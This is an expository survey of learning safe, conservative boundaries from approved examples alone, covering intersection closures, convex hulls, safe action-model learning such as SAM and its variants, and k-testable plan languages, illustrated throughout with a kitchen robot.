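A class is learnable from approved examples with no false acceptances exactly when its intersection closure has a finite VC dimension. The intersection closure contains every set formed by taking what several rules in the class all accept. Hanneke and colleagues attribute this result to Natarajan (1987) and Shvaytser (1990). For yes/no facts, where every class is finite, the VC dimension of the intersection closure must instead grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of facts.

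If V is that dimension, a number of examples proportional to (V + log(1/δ))/ε is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The intersection of two conjunctions is also a conjunction, since requiring two lists of conditions is the same as requiring one longer list. For conjunctions over 30 facts, V is 30.

Hanneke proved in 2024 that V can be found more easily as the size of the largest set of instances for which some rule accepts the whole set and, for each instance, some rule rejects that one and accepts all the others. He calls this size the one-centred star number. Approving the other instances in such a set cannot prove that the remaining one is safe, so a safe learner needs a separate example for each one it accepts. The 4,060 meals with three unusual facts form such a set for order 3.

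The star number can be far larger than the VC dimension of the original class. To have VC dimension k, a class must split some set of k points in all 2^k ways, while a star number of k requires only k + 1 of those ways. A class that is easy to learn with rejected examples can therefore be infeasible to learn without them.

### Limits and weighted scores

When facts include numbers, the counterpart of a conjunction is a rule that sets a lower and an upper limit for each number. The closure is the smallest box that contains the approved meals. It excludes a new meal only if at least one of the meal's numbers is above the highest or below the lowest value among the approved meals.

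With 30 numbers, the box has 60 limits. The robot's error is at most 10% if, at each limit, it has seen at least one example from the most extreme 1/600 of ordinary meals. About 4,300 examples are enough to do this with 95% confidence, so a box over 30 numbers is practical to learn.

A box limits each number separately, but food safety often involves trade-offs. For instance, rice can stay out of the fridge longer in a cool room. A rule can express this by computing a weighted sum of the minutes and the degrees, and accepting any meal whose sum is below a threshold. The accepted points form a halfspace, which in two dimensions is everything on one side of a straight line.

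If the robot doesn't know the weights or the threshold, the closure is the convex hull of the approved examples. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A straight line can separate any point outside the band from all the examples, so some choice of weights and threshold accepts the examples and rejects that point.

Halfspaces in the plane have a VC dimension of only 3, but no algorithm can learn them from approved examples alone. Suppose the ordinary approved meals lie on a circle in a chart of minutes against degrees. The convex hull of the meals the robot has seen touches the circle only at those meals, so the robot refuses every new meal on the circle, no matter how many examples it has seen. Any number of points on the circle form a star set, so the star number is infinite.

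### How quickly a convex hull fills up

The circle is a worst case, and real meals may be spread out more conveniently. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid) studies how many randomly chosen corners of an n-dimensional cube it takes for their hull to fill most of the cube. The threshold is about 1.213ⁿ corners, where the constant is 2/√e. As n grows, the expected share of the cube's volume inside the hull goes to zero if the number of corners stays below (1.213 − c)ⁿ for some fixed c > 0, and to one if it stays above (1.213 + c)ⁿ.

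The constant depends on how easily a flat cut can separate a point from the examples. A point lies outside the hull if some flat cut has the point on one side and all the examples on the other. For a typical point in the cube, the cut most likely to separate it from the examples has about one in 1.213ⁿ of the cube's corners on the point's side, so it takes about 1.213ⁿ random corners to get an example on that side.

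Brazitikos and Pafis (2026), in *Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures*, found a gap in the original proof, which relied on a smoothness property that can fail where the relevant shapes touch the boundary of the cube. They supplied the missing justification, so the result stands.

In 30 dimensions, 1.213ⁿ is only about 330, and in 100 dimensions it is about 245 million. These figures are rough, because the theorem describes the limit as n grows. They are also too low for the kitchen, where few meals have every number at its highest or lowest possible value. For points spread evenly inside the cube, *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points* (2023) gives the growth rate as an integral, which works out to about 2.14ⁿ points, or around 8 billion in 30 dimensions.

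Other shapes can require more examples. According to *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020), filling a ball in d dimensions takes roughly d to the power d/2 points, which is about 10²² for 30 dimensions.

The figure of 330 doesn't apply to 30 yes/no facts. Almost all of the cube's volume consists of points where facts are partly true, such as a dish that is 40% nut-free. Real states are the corners, and the hull of some corners never contains another corner. Brazitikos and Pafis point out that the share of corners inside the hull is therefore the share included in the sample. With 330 examples, the hull may fill a good part of the cube while containing only 330 of the billion states.

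For yes/no facts, a robot that allows any weighted score has to memorise. Suppose a rule gives a meal one point for each of its 30 facts that matches a particular state, and rejects the meal only if it scores 30. This weighted score accepts every state except that one. Hanneke and colleagues use the same observation to show that intersections of halfspaces can produce any set of corners. So although this class has a VC dimension of 31, using it to find the tightest boundary is no better than allowing every possible rule.

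Memorising can still be practical for some distributions. Brazitikos and Pafis also consider points with whole-number coordinates that lie within a fixed distance of the centre. If the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most 3, the number of examples the hull needs to capture most of the distribution grows roughly as n³, which is polynomial instead of exponential. In the kitchen, this would correspond to meals that differ from a standard meal in only a few small ways. The robot would need fewer examples because the meals vary so little, and it would still refuse a safe meal that varied more.

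### One possible exception

The class of rules that each mark at most one state as unsafe has a VC dimension of only 1, but intersecting these rules can produce any set of states, because each rule can remove one unwanted state. The closure is therefore just the list of approved meals. With 30 facts, the star number of this class is 2³⁰.

Adding such exceptions to a learnable class has much the same effect. Suppose the robot considers every conjunction, and also every conjunction with one arbitrary state removed. Any unseen state might be the exception, so the robot can accept only states it has seen. If the cook's conjunction allows 2²⁰ equally common states, the robot needs about 2.4 million examples instead of at most 360.

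A learner that makes no false acceptances can therefore generalise only if it assumes, before it sees any data, that there are no isolated exceptions. An example would be a meal that becomes toxic only with one exact combination of 30 ingredients. Ricin is different because it makes half of all states dangerous, and a single condition excludes them. We would need food chemistry to find out whether meals with isolated exceptions exist, because approving other meals does not help to answer that.

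### Answers that must belong to the class

The closure often doesn't belong to the class it came from. For weighted scores, it is a shape with many faces instead of a single score with a threshold. Operators might still insist on a rule from the class, for example because they know how to inspect a weighted score. A learner is called proper if it always outputs a rule from the class, and improper if it may output something else.

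Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, show that this requirement makes some learnable classes unlearnable. Their model is more lenient than Valiant's because it allows false acceptances as long as the total error is small on a distribution that includes both safe and unsafe instances. For improper learners, this leniency does not change which classes are learnable. The intersection closure must still have finite VC dimension, a result they credit to Gereb-Graus (1989). The distribution may put half its weight on an instance whose safety the approved examples do not determine, so a wrong guess about that instance can make the total error large.

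The paper's simplest example has three instances and two rules. In kitchen terms, the instances are plain rice, rice with a red sauce and rice with a green sauce, and each rule allows plain rice and one of the sauced dishes. Suppose the cook approves only plain rice. An improper learner can accept plain rice alone, but a proper learner has to choose one of the two rules and so accept one of the sauces, and it can't determine which from any number of plain rice examples.

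Natarajan showed that a proper learner can avoid all false acceptances only if its class contains all its closures. He conjectured that the same is true if the learner may make a small average error. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with a class whose rules allow only rice, only lentils, or both plus one further dish from an infinite menu. If the learner has seen plenty of rice and lentils but no third dish, the closure is rice and lentils, which is not a rule in the class. The learner can instead add a dish chosen at random from a list of 1,000. Each wrong dish then has at most a 0.1% chance of being chosen, so the expected share of false acceptances is at most 0.1%.

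But the rule it outputs nearly always accepts a wrong dish. This is harmless if dishes arrive at random and the wrong one is rare. Still, adding an arbitrary unapproved dish only to give the rule the right form is a strange way to build a conservative boundary.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class is properly learnable in their model exactly when it has a finite VC dimension and its rules can spread the risk in this way. Spreading the risk means that for any share η, however small, there is a fixed number M such that, for any approved examples, one can list M rules that fit them, with each instance outside the closure appearing in at most a share η of the rules. The three-instance class fails this condition because, in any list made from its two rules, one of the sauces appears in at least half the entries.

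Some classes require the learner to use random choices. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, describe a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a proper learner without randomness exists. This result requires a very large uncountable set of instances. For a finite list of facts or a countably infinite set of states, their conditions determine whether such a learner exists.

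For a conservative boundary, the three rice dishes seem more important than the logic because they show that insisting on a tidy rule can force a learner to accept something no example supports.

### Allowing a small average error

Despite the negative results, people have learned successfully from approved examples in fields such as ecology and bioinformatics, where confirmed negative cases are often missing. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) explains part of this success by giving the learner a reference sample of unlabelled instances in addition to the approved examples. In the kitchen, this sample might be a record of meals from many restaurants, with no information about which were safe.

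The reference sample need not match the meals that come up in practice, but it must not miss whole regions of them. In the simplest case, no set of meals may be more than 1/σ times as common in practice as in the reference distribution. For example, if half of the reference meals come from the real distribution and the rest are junk, σ is 1/2.

Under this assumption, every class with finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including weighted scores. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to (VC dimension + log(1/δ))/(εσ)², up to logarithmic factors. For weighted scores over 30 numbers, with 10% error, 95% confidence and σ = 1/2, this is about 14,000, ignoring the constant and logarithmic factors. A weaker form of the assumption, which allows sets that are rare in the reference distribution to be much more common in practice, raises the figure to several million.

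The reference sample helps because it shows what a rule accepts besides the approved examples. A rule that accepts everything fits the approved meals perfectly, but it also accepts every reference meal. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues looks for rules that cover the approved examples while accepting little of the reference sample. Yudkowsky similarly wants a rule that accepts few things compared with other fairly simple rules, though here the reference distribution determines what counts as "few". The algorithm is improper, and Lee and colleagues show that proper learning is impossible in general even with the reference sample.

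Knowing that safe meals are common would not be enough. Lee and colleagues prove that the old impossibility results still hold if the learner has no reference sample but knows that safe instances make up at least a fixed share of all instances.

However, the guarantee covers only average error. In the earlier class with one possible exception, if the reference sample is spread evenly over the 2³⁰ states and σ = 1/2, the hidden dangerous state can account for at most about two in a billion of the meals encountered in practice. A robot that accepts every state therefore satisfies the guarantee without seeing any examples. The dangerous state stays inside the boundary, and a robot that chooses its own meals may select it far more often than the assumption about the distribution allows.

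## Learning when an action is safe from successful plans

One way to keep a robot's plans close to approved ones is to draw a separate boundary for each action, around the states in which people have performed it. Safe action model (SAM) learning does this from records of successful plans. Twelve actions can form about 430 million eight-step sequences, but the robot has to learn only 12 boundaries, and it can then combine the actions in orders nobody has shown it.

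### Preconditions and effects

Classical planning languages such as STRIPS and PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) describe an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can perform it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. For example, cutting raw chicken might require that the chicken is thawed, and it makes "chicken cut" true and "board clean" false. An action model lists every action with its preconditions and effects. A program called a planner can use this model to search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal.

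Writing an action model by hand is slow and error-prone. A robot could learn one by trial and error, unless even a single failed plan is unacceptable. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, give the example of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably can't make a new plan if the first one fails. Their algorithm therefore uses only records of successful runs. Each record lists every action in the run, along with the states before and after it.

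For each action, the algorithm applies two rules:

- The learned precondition keeps every fact that had the same value each time someone performed the action.
- The learned effects are all the changes that the records show between the state before the action and the state after it.

The first rule is the crossing-out procedure for conjunctions, so the learned precondition is the closure of the states in which people performed the action.

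### Three runs in a kitchen

Suppose that cutting raw chicken really requires only that the chicken is thawed and not yet cut, and that it dirties both the board and the apron. The robot doesn't know this. It has records of three runs, and an arrow marks a fact that changed during the step:

| Fact | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Learned precondition | Learned effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken thawed | yes | yes | yes | must be yes | none |
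| Chicken cut | no → yes | no → yes | no → yes | must be no | becomes yes |
| Board clean | yes → no | no | yes → no | none | becomes no |
| Oven hot | yes | yes | no | none | none |
| Apron clean | no | no | no | must be no | none |
| Radio on | yes | yes | yes | must be yes | none |

After the first run, the robot would cut chicken only in an identical state. The second run starts with a dirty board, which removes the condition on the board, and the third starts with a cold oven, which removes the condition on the oven. The radio was on in every run, so the robot won't cut chicken with the radio off until it has a record of someone doing so. After three runs, the learned rule permits cutting in 4 of the 64 possible states, including one that did not occur in any run, while the true rule permits it in 16.

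The apron was already dirty before every run, so the records never show it getting dirty, and the learned effects omit this change. The omission doesn't cause a wrong prediction, because the learned precondition requires the apron to be dirty already.

### Why every plan works

Stern and Juba call a learned action model safe if, whenever it permits an action in a state, the agent can actually perform the action there and the result is exactly the state the model predicts.

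The proof that SAM's model is safe follows the kitchen example. A real precondition held every time the action succeeded, so the algorithm never crosses it out. Every learned effect is real, because only the action could have caused the change. If the model misses a real effect, then in every run the fact already had the value that effect would give it. The learned precondition therefore requires that value, so the missed effect changes nothing in any state where the model allows the action.

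Every plan made with the learned model also works, however long it is and even if no run contained anything like it. The first step works and leads to the predicted state. The model checked the second step in that same state, so the second step works too, and so on to the end. This holds for any number of runs, as does the closure's freedom from false acceptances.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no safe learner can permit more than this, for the same reason that no safe learner can accept a state outside the closure.

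### How many runs the robot needs

Plans made with a tight model never fail, but the model can fail to solve problems that have a solution. The error ε in Stern and Juba's theorem measures only these unsolved problems. They assume that new problems, each with a starting state and a goal, come from the same source as the recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot then finds a plan for all but a share ε of the new problems.

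The guarantee depends on who produced the runs. If the cook can't work out how to prepare a certain banquet, no run shows how to do it, and the theorem doesn't cover that banquet.

The robot's failure to find a plan is much less reliable evidence than a plan it finds. Suppose 90% of requests are possible and the robot fails to solve 10% of those. Then 9% of all requests are possible but unsolved and 10% are impossible, so when the robot finds no plan, one exists about 47% of the time.

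For yes/no facts, the theorem says that this many runs are enough, where A is the number of actions and X the number of facts:

(2 ln 2) × A/ε × (X + log₂(2A/δ)).

With 30 facts, 12 actions, 10% error and 95% confidence, this is about 6,500 runs. With 60 facts it is about 11,500.

The proof counts possible preconditions the way the bound for conjunctions counts rules. Each action can require a fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so 30 facts and 12 actions give 3³⁶⁰ possible sets of preconditions. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, so the number of runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of facts times the number of actions. With enough runs, the learned preconditions will probably block a step in only a small share of ordinary runs. If they block no step of the plan the cook would use, the planner can at least find that plan.

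Stern and Juba also set aside half of ε for actions so rare that they might not appear in any run. They count only two options for each fact, leaving out "ignore". With all three options, the same argument gives about 8,000 runs. A kitchen that carries out 100 plans a day would collect that many in 80 days.

### Templates for actions

The 2017 algorithm treats "cut the chicken on the red board" and "cut the chicken on the blue board" as unrelated actions, so the robot needs many more runs in a kitchen with many boards. Juba and colleagues avoid this by learning templates with blanks, such as "cut [food] on [board]". Everything the robot learns about a template applies to every object that can fill the blanks.

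One example in the paper has a truck, a package and three locations. A single run in which the truck drives from A to B and then to C gives the exact preconditions and effects of driving between any two places. Three short runs are enough to learn driving, loading and unloading completely. Without templates, the robot would need at least one recorded step for each of ten separate actions.

The number of runs that suffices is now

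(2 ln 3 × S + ln(1/δ))/ε,

where S counts the ways in which the blanks of an action can fill the blanks of a relation, added up over all actions and relations. The relation "[truck] is at [location]" fits driving in two ways, because driving has a starting place and a destination. It fits loading and unloading in one way each. The relation "[package] is on [truck]" fits loading and unloading in one way each and doesn't fit driving, which involves no package. S is therefore 6, and with 5% error and 95% confidence the formula gives 324 runs. The example doesn't count a relation for the place where a package lies. Adding one raises S to 8 and the number of runs to 412.

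S does not depend on the number of trucks, packages or places, so a company with 1,000 trucks needs no more runs than a company with one. But S depends heavily on how many blanks a relation has. If an action has four blanks of some type and a relation has three of the same type, that pair alone adds 4³ = 64 to S.

The theorem assumes that no object fills two blanks of the same action at once. Suppose the only record of a two-blank action has the same cloth in both blanks, and the cloth gets wet. The robot can't tell whether the action wets the object in the first blank, the second, or both. Juba and colleagues have a version of the algorithm that remains safe in such cases, but the model it produces can be exponentially large.

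The algorithm can also learn k-CNF preconditions. According to Juba and colleagues, this raises the main term of the bound to the power k, so increasing the interaction order k raises the number of examples in the bound as much here as it does for judging single states.

### One or two runs in competition domains

Juba and colleagues tested SAM on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, a standard source of test problems for planning research. The domains include stacking blocks, the Towers of Hanoi and pushing boxes around a warehouse. A planner that knew the true rules produced the runs, and SAM received them one step at a time until its model was equivalent to the true one.

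SAM found the true model from a single run in eleven of the twelve domains and from two runs in the other, which involves rearranging parked cars. With 14 cars, those two runs contained 72 steps. FAMA, a learning algorithm without a safety guarantee, also found the true model every time, but it needed 98 steps with the same number of cars. In a domain where two robots paint floor tiles, SAM needed 16 steps on the largest floor and FAMA needed 52.

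These numbers are far below the hundreds of runs that the theorem requires. The theorem has to cover even the least helpful source of runs, while a single run in these domains uses the same few templates repeatedly with different objects. None of the domains has more than 7 actions or 10 relations. The domains also favoured SAM because their rules have exactly the form it assumes. The experimenters knew when to stop only because they knew the true model. A robot in a real kitchen has no way to tell whether a condition it hasn't yet ruled out is a real precondition or is irrelevant, like the radio.

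### Numbers in the precondition

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends SAM to facts that carry numbers. It assumes that numeric preconditions are linear inequalities, all of which must hold. If an agent can perform an action in two states, it can then also do so in every state on the straight line between them. The learned precondition is therefore the convex hull of the states in which the action was recorded. If the cook has served rice that stood for 20 minutes in a room at 24 °C, and rice that stood for 60 minutes at 16 °C, the robot may serve rice that stood for 40 minutes at 20 °C. The robot learns numeric effects by fitting a linear formula to the values before and after the action.

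Mordoch and colleagues' first algorithm, N-SAM, doesn't permit an action that involves n numbers until it has at least n + 1 records that don't all lie in one flat slice of the space. An improved version, N-SAM*, builds the hull inside the slice the records cover. With one record, it permits the action only in that exact state, and with two, it permits the action anywhere on the line segment between them. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can permit more.

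However, a robot can't safely learn even a condition as simple as x ≤ y if all it knows is that the condition is some linear inequality in two numbers. The proof shows that a safe learner for actions could also learn such inequalities from approved examples alone, which is known to be impossible. It turns each approved point into a one-step run by adding a fact called "done", which starts out false. The only available action makes "done" true, and "done" is the goal of every problem, so the robot can solve a problem only by performing the action. If it safely solved 90% of the problems, its precondition would accept 90% of ordinary approved points and no forbidden ones.

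This is impossible, as the example of ordinary meals on a circle illustrates. Mordoch and colleagues rely on Paul Goldberg's 1992 thesis for this result.

The obstacle is that the robot isn't given the relative weights of x and y. If a designer adds the difference y − x to the list of facts, x ≤ y becomes a lower limit on that one number. When this is the only condition, about 30 runs are enough to learn it with at most 10% error and 95% confidence.

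### Tests with numbers

Since the worst case is hopeless, the hulls' performance on ordinary problems matters. Mordoch and colleagues tested both algorithms on ten domains, using up to 80 runs for learning and 20 new problems for testing, and averaged the results over five splits of the problems. They compared both algorithms with PlanMiner, which learns simpler preconditions and gives no safety guarantee. The table shows six of the domains. "Valid uses permitted" is how often, on average, the model learned from all 80 runs permitted an action in the test states where that action was possible.

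| Domain | Valid uses permitted, N-SAM* | Valid uses permitted, PlanMiner | Test problems where PlanMiner's plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 64% | 100% | 31% |
| Depots | 36% | 100% | 4% |
| Farmland | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Rovers | 44% | 86% | 36% |
| Sailing | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Zenotravel | 65% | 96% | 1% |

No plan from N-SAM or N-SAM* failed in any domain. They solved more problems than PlanMiner in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Zenotravel, but mostly fewer in Depots and Rovers.

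In Sailing, 90% of the actions that PlanMiner's model permitted in the test states were actually possible, but all of its plans failed. A plan fails if any step fails, and a planner probably also tends to take the shortcuts that a missing precondition allows.

A tight boundary hurts planning less than one would expect from the table, because a planner needs only one permitted route to the goal. In Zenotravel, where planes carry passengers between cities, N-SAM* solved 75% of the test problems after a few runs, when its model permitted less than 60% of valid uses.

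In a domain based on the game Minecraft, though, N-SAM* still permitted only about 3% of valid uses at the end. An action there can involve six numbers, so the hull fills slowly. The model also had an extra condition that ruled out every action for a player who has a pogo stick. The goal was always to make one, so in every recorded step the player didn't have one yet.

The experiments needed some human help because the program that computes the hulls can't handle more than eight dimensions. For two domains whose rules multiply variables together, the experimenters specified which products mattered. Rounding errors also add up over a long plan, and the guarantee holds despite them only if the recorded states are some distance from the true limits and the goal contains no numbers.

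### Effects that depend on circumstances

Some actions have an effect only under certain conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that cures the flu but causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If no recorded patient had that blood type, a safe model must not permit the medicine for patients with it.

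Their algorithm, Conditional-SAM, starts with every possible trigger for every possible effect and crosses out those that the runs rule out. While several triggers for an effect remain, the model permits the action in a state only if none of them holds, all of them hold, or the affected fact already has the value that the effect would give it. In these cases, the result is the same whichever trigger is correct. A designer has to tell the algorithm the largest number of facts that a trigger can combine.

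That number largely determines how many runs the robot needs. Applied to 30 facts and 12 actions, with 10% error and 95% confidence, the count in their proof gives these figures:

| Facts in a trigger, at most | Possible triggers for each effect | Runs that always suffice | Time at 100 plans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 308,000 | 8 years |
| 2 | 1,801 | 9 million | 250 years |
| 3 | 34,281 | 171 million | 4,700 years |

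These are upper limits, but Mordoch and colleagues prove that every safe learner faces the same kind of growth. In their hard case, an action might have a harmful side effect when one combination of n facts holds. For example, a spice might cause a reaction only in a stew with three particular ingredients. Adding the spice safely to other stews doesn't rule this out, so the robot needs a record for nearly every combination. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with n, but for a fixed n it grows only as a power of the number of facts.

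Real domains can be much easier than this. After only a few runs, Conditional-SAM's models solved most of the test problems in most of the six competition domains that Mordoch and colleagues tried.

### Chance, noise and missing observations

The basic algorithm needs complete and correct records, and it assumes that an action always has the same effects in the same state. A single wrong reading, such as recording thawed chicken as not thawed, makes the algorithm drop a real precondition, just as a mistaken approval does.

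Juba and colleagues think SAM can handle random errors in the records if the error rate is known or is the same for every fact. The model would then be safe only with high probability, because an unlucky series of errors could always remove a real condition. If the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the world is also random, safe learning seems impossible, because the robot can't tell a real precondition that its sensors sometimes misread from a fact that merely tends to accompany the action.

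Later work has relaxed the assumptions one by one. A 2022 version of SAM allows effects that depend on chance, and a 2024 version allows runs in which some facts are hidden. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps track of every action model that fits the demonstrations. Like SAM, its most pessimistic model never lets the agent take a wrong step.

Two papers from 2026 handle messier settings differently. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) lets the agent experiment. The agent keeps several candidate models and chooses the actions for which their predictions differ most, since the outcome will eliminate some of them. It starts with simple candidates and adds more complex conditions only when the data contradict the simple ones. The method tolerates noisy observations, and it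 worked on six standard domains and in two tasks with a real robot arm. The agent learns faster because it tries actions whose effects are still uncertain, whereas SAM rules out those actions to avoid the risk.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts from images instead of lists of facts. The robot has to infer which facts hold in each image while it is still learning what the actions do, and the model uses probabilities to express uncertainty about both. Such a model can show that a plan will probably work, which is weaker than SAM's guarantee that it will.

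### Executable and approved

In all of this work, "safe" means that an action does what the model predicts, not that people would approve of the result. A robot can serve undercooked chicken without any step failing. Mordoch and colleagues justify the word partly on the grounds that designers can add their own rules to a safe action model. If a designer forbids plans that serve raw chicken to a guest, any plan that obeys this rule in the planner's predictions also obeys it in the kitchen.

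SAM can also learn some of the cook's standards without any added rule. It keeps as a precondition every fact that held each time the cook took an action, whether physics required it or the cook insisted on it. If the cook has only ever served chicken that was cooked through, the robot keeps "cooked through" as a condition for serving it. The proof that SAM never removes a real precondition doesn't depend on why the condition held. So if the cook's standards for each action are a list of conditions on the current state, the robot will respect them.

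This works only if the cook approves of every recorded run, since a run can reach its goal in a way the cook would not accept. Standards about combinations of facts need a higher interaction order. Checking each action in its current state can also miss harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

### Facts missing from the vocabulary

SAM can't prevent harm that its list of facts doesn't cover. Suppose the robot has a template for cleaning a surface with a product, and the runs show people cleaning floors with bleach and chopping boards with soap. Its list contains "surface is clean" but nothing about bleach residue or which surfaces touch food. The template then lets the robot clean a chopping board with bleach and slice salad on it. Every fact on the list turns out as predicted, but the salad is contaminated with bleach. Templates reduce the number of examples needed by assuming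 that objects of the same type are alike in every way the list leaves out. That assumption fails here because chopping boards touch food and floors don't.

A missing fact can also break the narrower guarantee that plans work. If the gas was on during every run but the list doesn't mention gas, the robot will plan to light the stove even when the gas is off. More successful runs don't help, because the gas is on in those too.

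Adding facts to the list requires fairly few extra examples. In the kitchen with 30 facts and 12 actions, ten more facts raise the sufficient number of runs from about 8,000 to 10,600. A designer can therefore include many facts that may turn out to be irrelevant. Facts that have never varied, such as the absence of bleach on the board, are especially useful to include because SAM will keep each one as a precondition until a run contradicts it. But someone still has to think of bleach, or a trained network has to learn it from data, and the robot needs a way to detect it.

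## Judging a whole plan rather than its steps

Cleaning a sink with bleach is safe, and so is descaling it with vinegar, but doing one straight after the other releases chlorine gas. If the robot's list of facts includes bleach residue, it can learn a precondition for the vinegar step that prevents this. Without that fact, each step looks acceptable in the state where it happens, so the robot has to judge the sequence as well as the steps.

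There are far more possible plans than states. Choosing among 50 actions at each of 20 steps gives 50²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10³³, possible plans, while 30 facts give about a billion states. The number of approved plans the robot needs depends on the kind of rule that separates good plans from bad ones.

### Forbidden pairs and triples

Suppose the cook's only rule is that certain actions must never directly follow certain others. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ordered pairs of actions. The robot starts by forbidding all of them and allows a pair once it appears in an approved plan. This is the crossing-out procedure again, so it produces the closure, and the robot never accepts a plan that breaks the cook's rule.

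Each pair is either forbidden or allowed, which makes 2^2,500 possible rules. For 10% error and 95% confidence, the formula ln(N/δ)/ε gives

(2,500 × ln 2 + ln 20)/0.1 = (1,732.9 + 3.0)/0.1 ≈ 17,400 approved plans.

If the cook forbids triples of consecutive actions instead, there are 125,000 possible prohibitions, and the same calculation gives about 866,000 plans. A kitchen that carries out 100 approved plans a day would collect enough plans for pairs in six months and enough for triples in 24 years.

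| Actions in each prohibition | Possible prohibitions | Plans needed if actions are evenly mixed | Plans needed in a hard case | Plans that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 110 | 380 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 690 | 5,500 | 17,400 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 36,000 | 271,000 | 866,000 |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 1.9 million | 13 million | 43 million |

In the evenly mixed case, nearly every combination is allowed and each ordinary plan consists of 50 randomly chosen actions, so the robot sees many new combinations in each plan. In the hard case, every ordinary plan repeats one routine action except for a single unusual run of the given length, and all such runs are equally common. The robot therefore sees only one combination that matters in each plan.

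The length of the plan does not appear in the formula. With 40 steps instead of 20, the number of possible plans rises to about 9 × 10⁶⁷, but 17,400 approved plans are still enough to learn the forbidden pairs.

The calculation assumes that the cook's rule consists entirely of such prohibitions, that the robot knows how many actions each one can involve, and that every approval is correct. The approved plans also have to come from the same source as the ordinary plans we use to measure the 10% false-refusal rate.

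A rule can also cover actions that are separated by other steps. "Never use vinegar at any point after bleach" is still about an ordered pair, so 17,400 plans again suffice for rules of this kind. This rule is safer than the rule about consecutive actions, which allows vinegar if the robot wipes a table in between, but it forbids vinegar even after a thorough rinse. "No vinegar after bleach without a rinse in between" involves three actions, so there are at most 125,000 rules like it and the figure for triples applies, however many steps separate the bleach from the vinegar.

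If the robot checks runs of actions that are too short, it can combine parts of safe plans into a dangerous one. Suppose the cook approves "thaw tuna, slice, serve" and "thaw chicken, slice, cook, serve". Every pair of consecutive actions in "thaw chicken, slice, serve" appears in one of these plans, so a robot that checks only pairs serves raw chicken. Checking triples prevents this, but if the cook always arranges the slices on a plate before serving or cooking them, the robot has to check runs of four. Each extra action in a run multiplies the number of possible prohibitions by 50.

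Describing the state better can require far fewer examples than considering longer runs of actions. If the robot keeps track of whether the food is raw chicken and whether it is cooked, a condition on serving excludes raw chicken no matter how long ago the robot thawed it. One pinch of salt is fine, but ten ruin the soup. To forbid ten pinches by listing combinations of actions, the robot would have to consider runs of ten actions. If it counts the pinches instead, the rule is a single upper limit, which it can learn from about 30 approved plans.

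### Which sets of plans can be identified

Computer scientists have studied this problem as language learning since the 1960s. A language is any set of strings of symbols. Here the symbols are actions, the strings are plans, and the language is the set of acceptable plans. A language is regular if a device with a fixed amount of memory can read a string once from start to finish and determine whether it belongs. A rule that forbids certain pairs of adjacent actions defines a regular language, because the device only has to store the previous action.

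In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone. In his model, the learner sees an endless stream of acceptable strings that eventually includes every such string, and it guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language, even if it never detects that they have.

To see why this is impossible, suppose the only action is "stir", and the cook's rule is either "stir at most n times" or "stir as often as you like". If the robot can learn every rule with a limit, it must eventually guess "at most once" when it has only seen plans with one stir. The cook can then add plans with two stirs until the robot guesses "at most twice", then plans with three, and so on. This stream eventually contains every number of stirs, so it is a proper presentation of "as often as you like", but the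 robot never stops changing its guess. If a robot instead guesses "as often as you like" after seeing ten stirs, and the limit is ten, no approved plan will show that the guess is wrong.

Short windows avoid this problem. A k-testable language is one that we can define by listing which runs of k actions may occur, along with which runs of k − 1 actions may begin or end a plan, and any permitted plans that are shorter still. Pedro García and Enrique Vidal developed methods for learning such languages from positive examples alone. For k = 2, suppose the cook approves two plans:

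- wash board, cut chicken, wash board;
- wash board, slice salad, wash board.

The robot then allows four pairs, and it requires plans to begin and end with washing. It accepts "wash, cut chicken, wash, slice salad, wash", which it has never seen, and refuses "wash, cut chicken, slice salad, wash", which would contaminate the salad. It also refuses the harmless sequence of slicing the salad and then cutting the chicken, until the cook approves a plan with that pair.

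With three actions, the robot's list can hold at most nine pairs, three beginnings and three endings. Each new plan can only add to the list, so it can change at most 15 times before the robot settles. Everything that belongs on the list appears in some acceptable plan, so the robot eventually sees it. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (Linard, de la Higuera and Vaandrager, 2018) shows that the robot's guess is always the smallest k-testable language that contains the examples, which makes it the closure.

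Linard and colleagues also deal with splicing. Their examples are industrial printing jobs, which belong to families such as books and newspapers. A single list of windows may allow a job that begins like one family and ends like another, so they start with a separate list for each job and merge lists that are close under a distance they define. A robot that kept tuna plans and chicken plans apart in this way would not serve the raw chicken, but one wrong merge would allow that mistake again.

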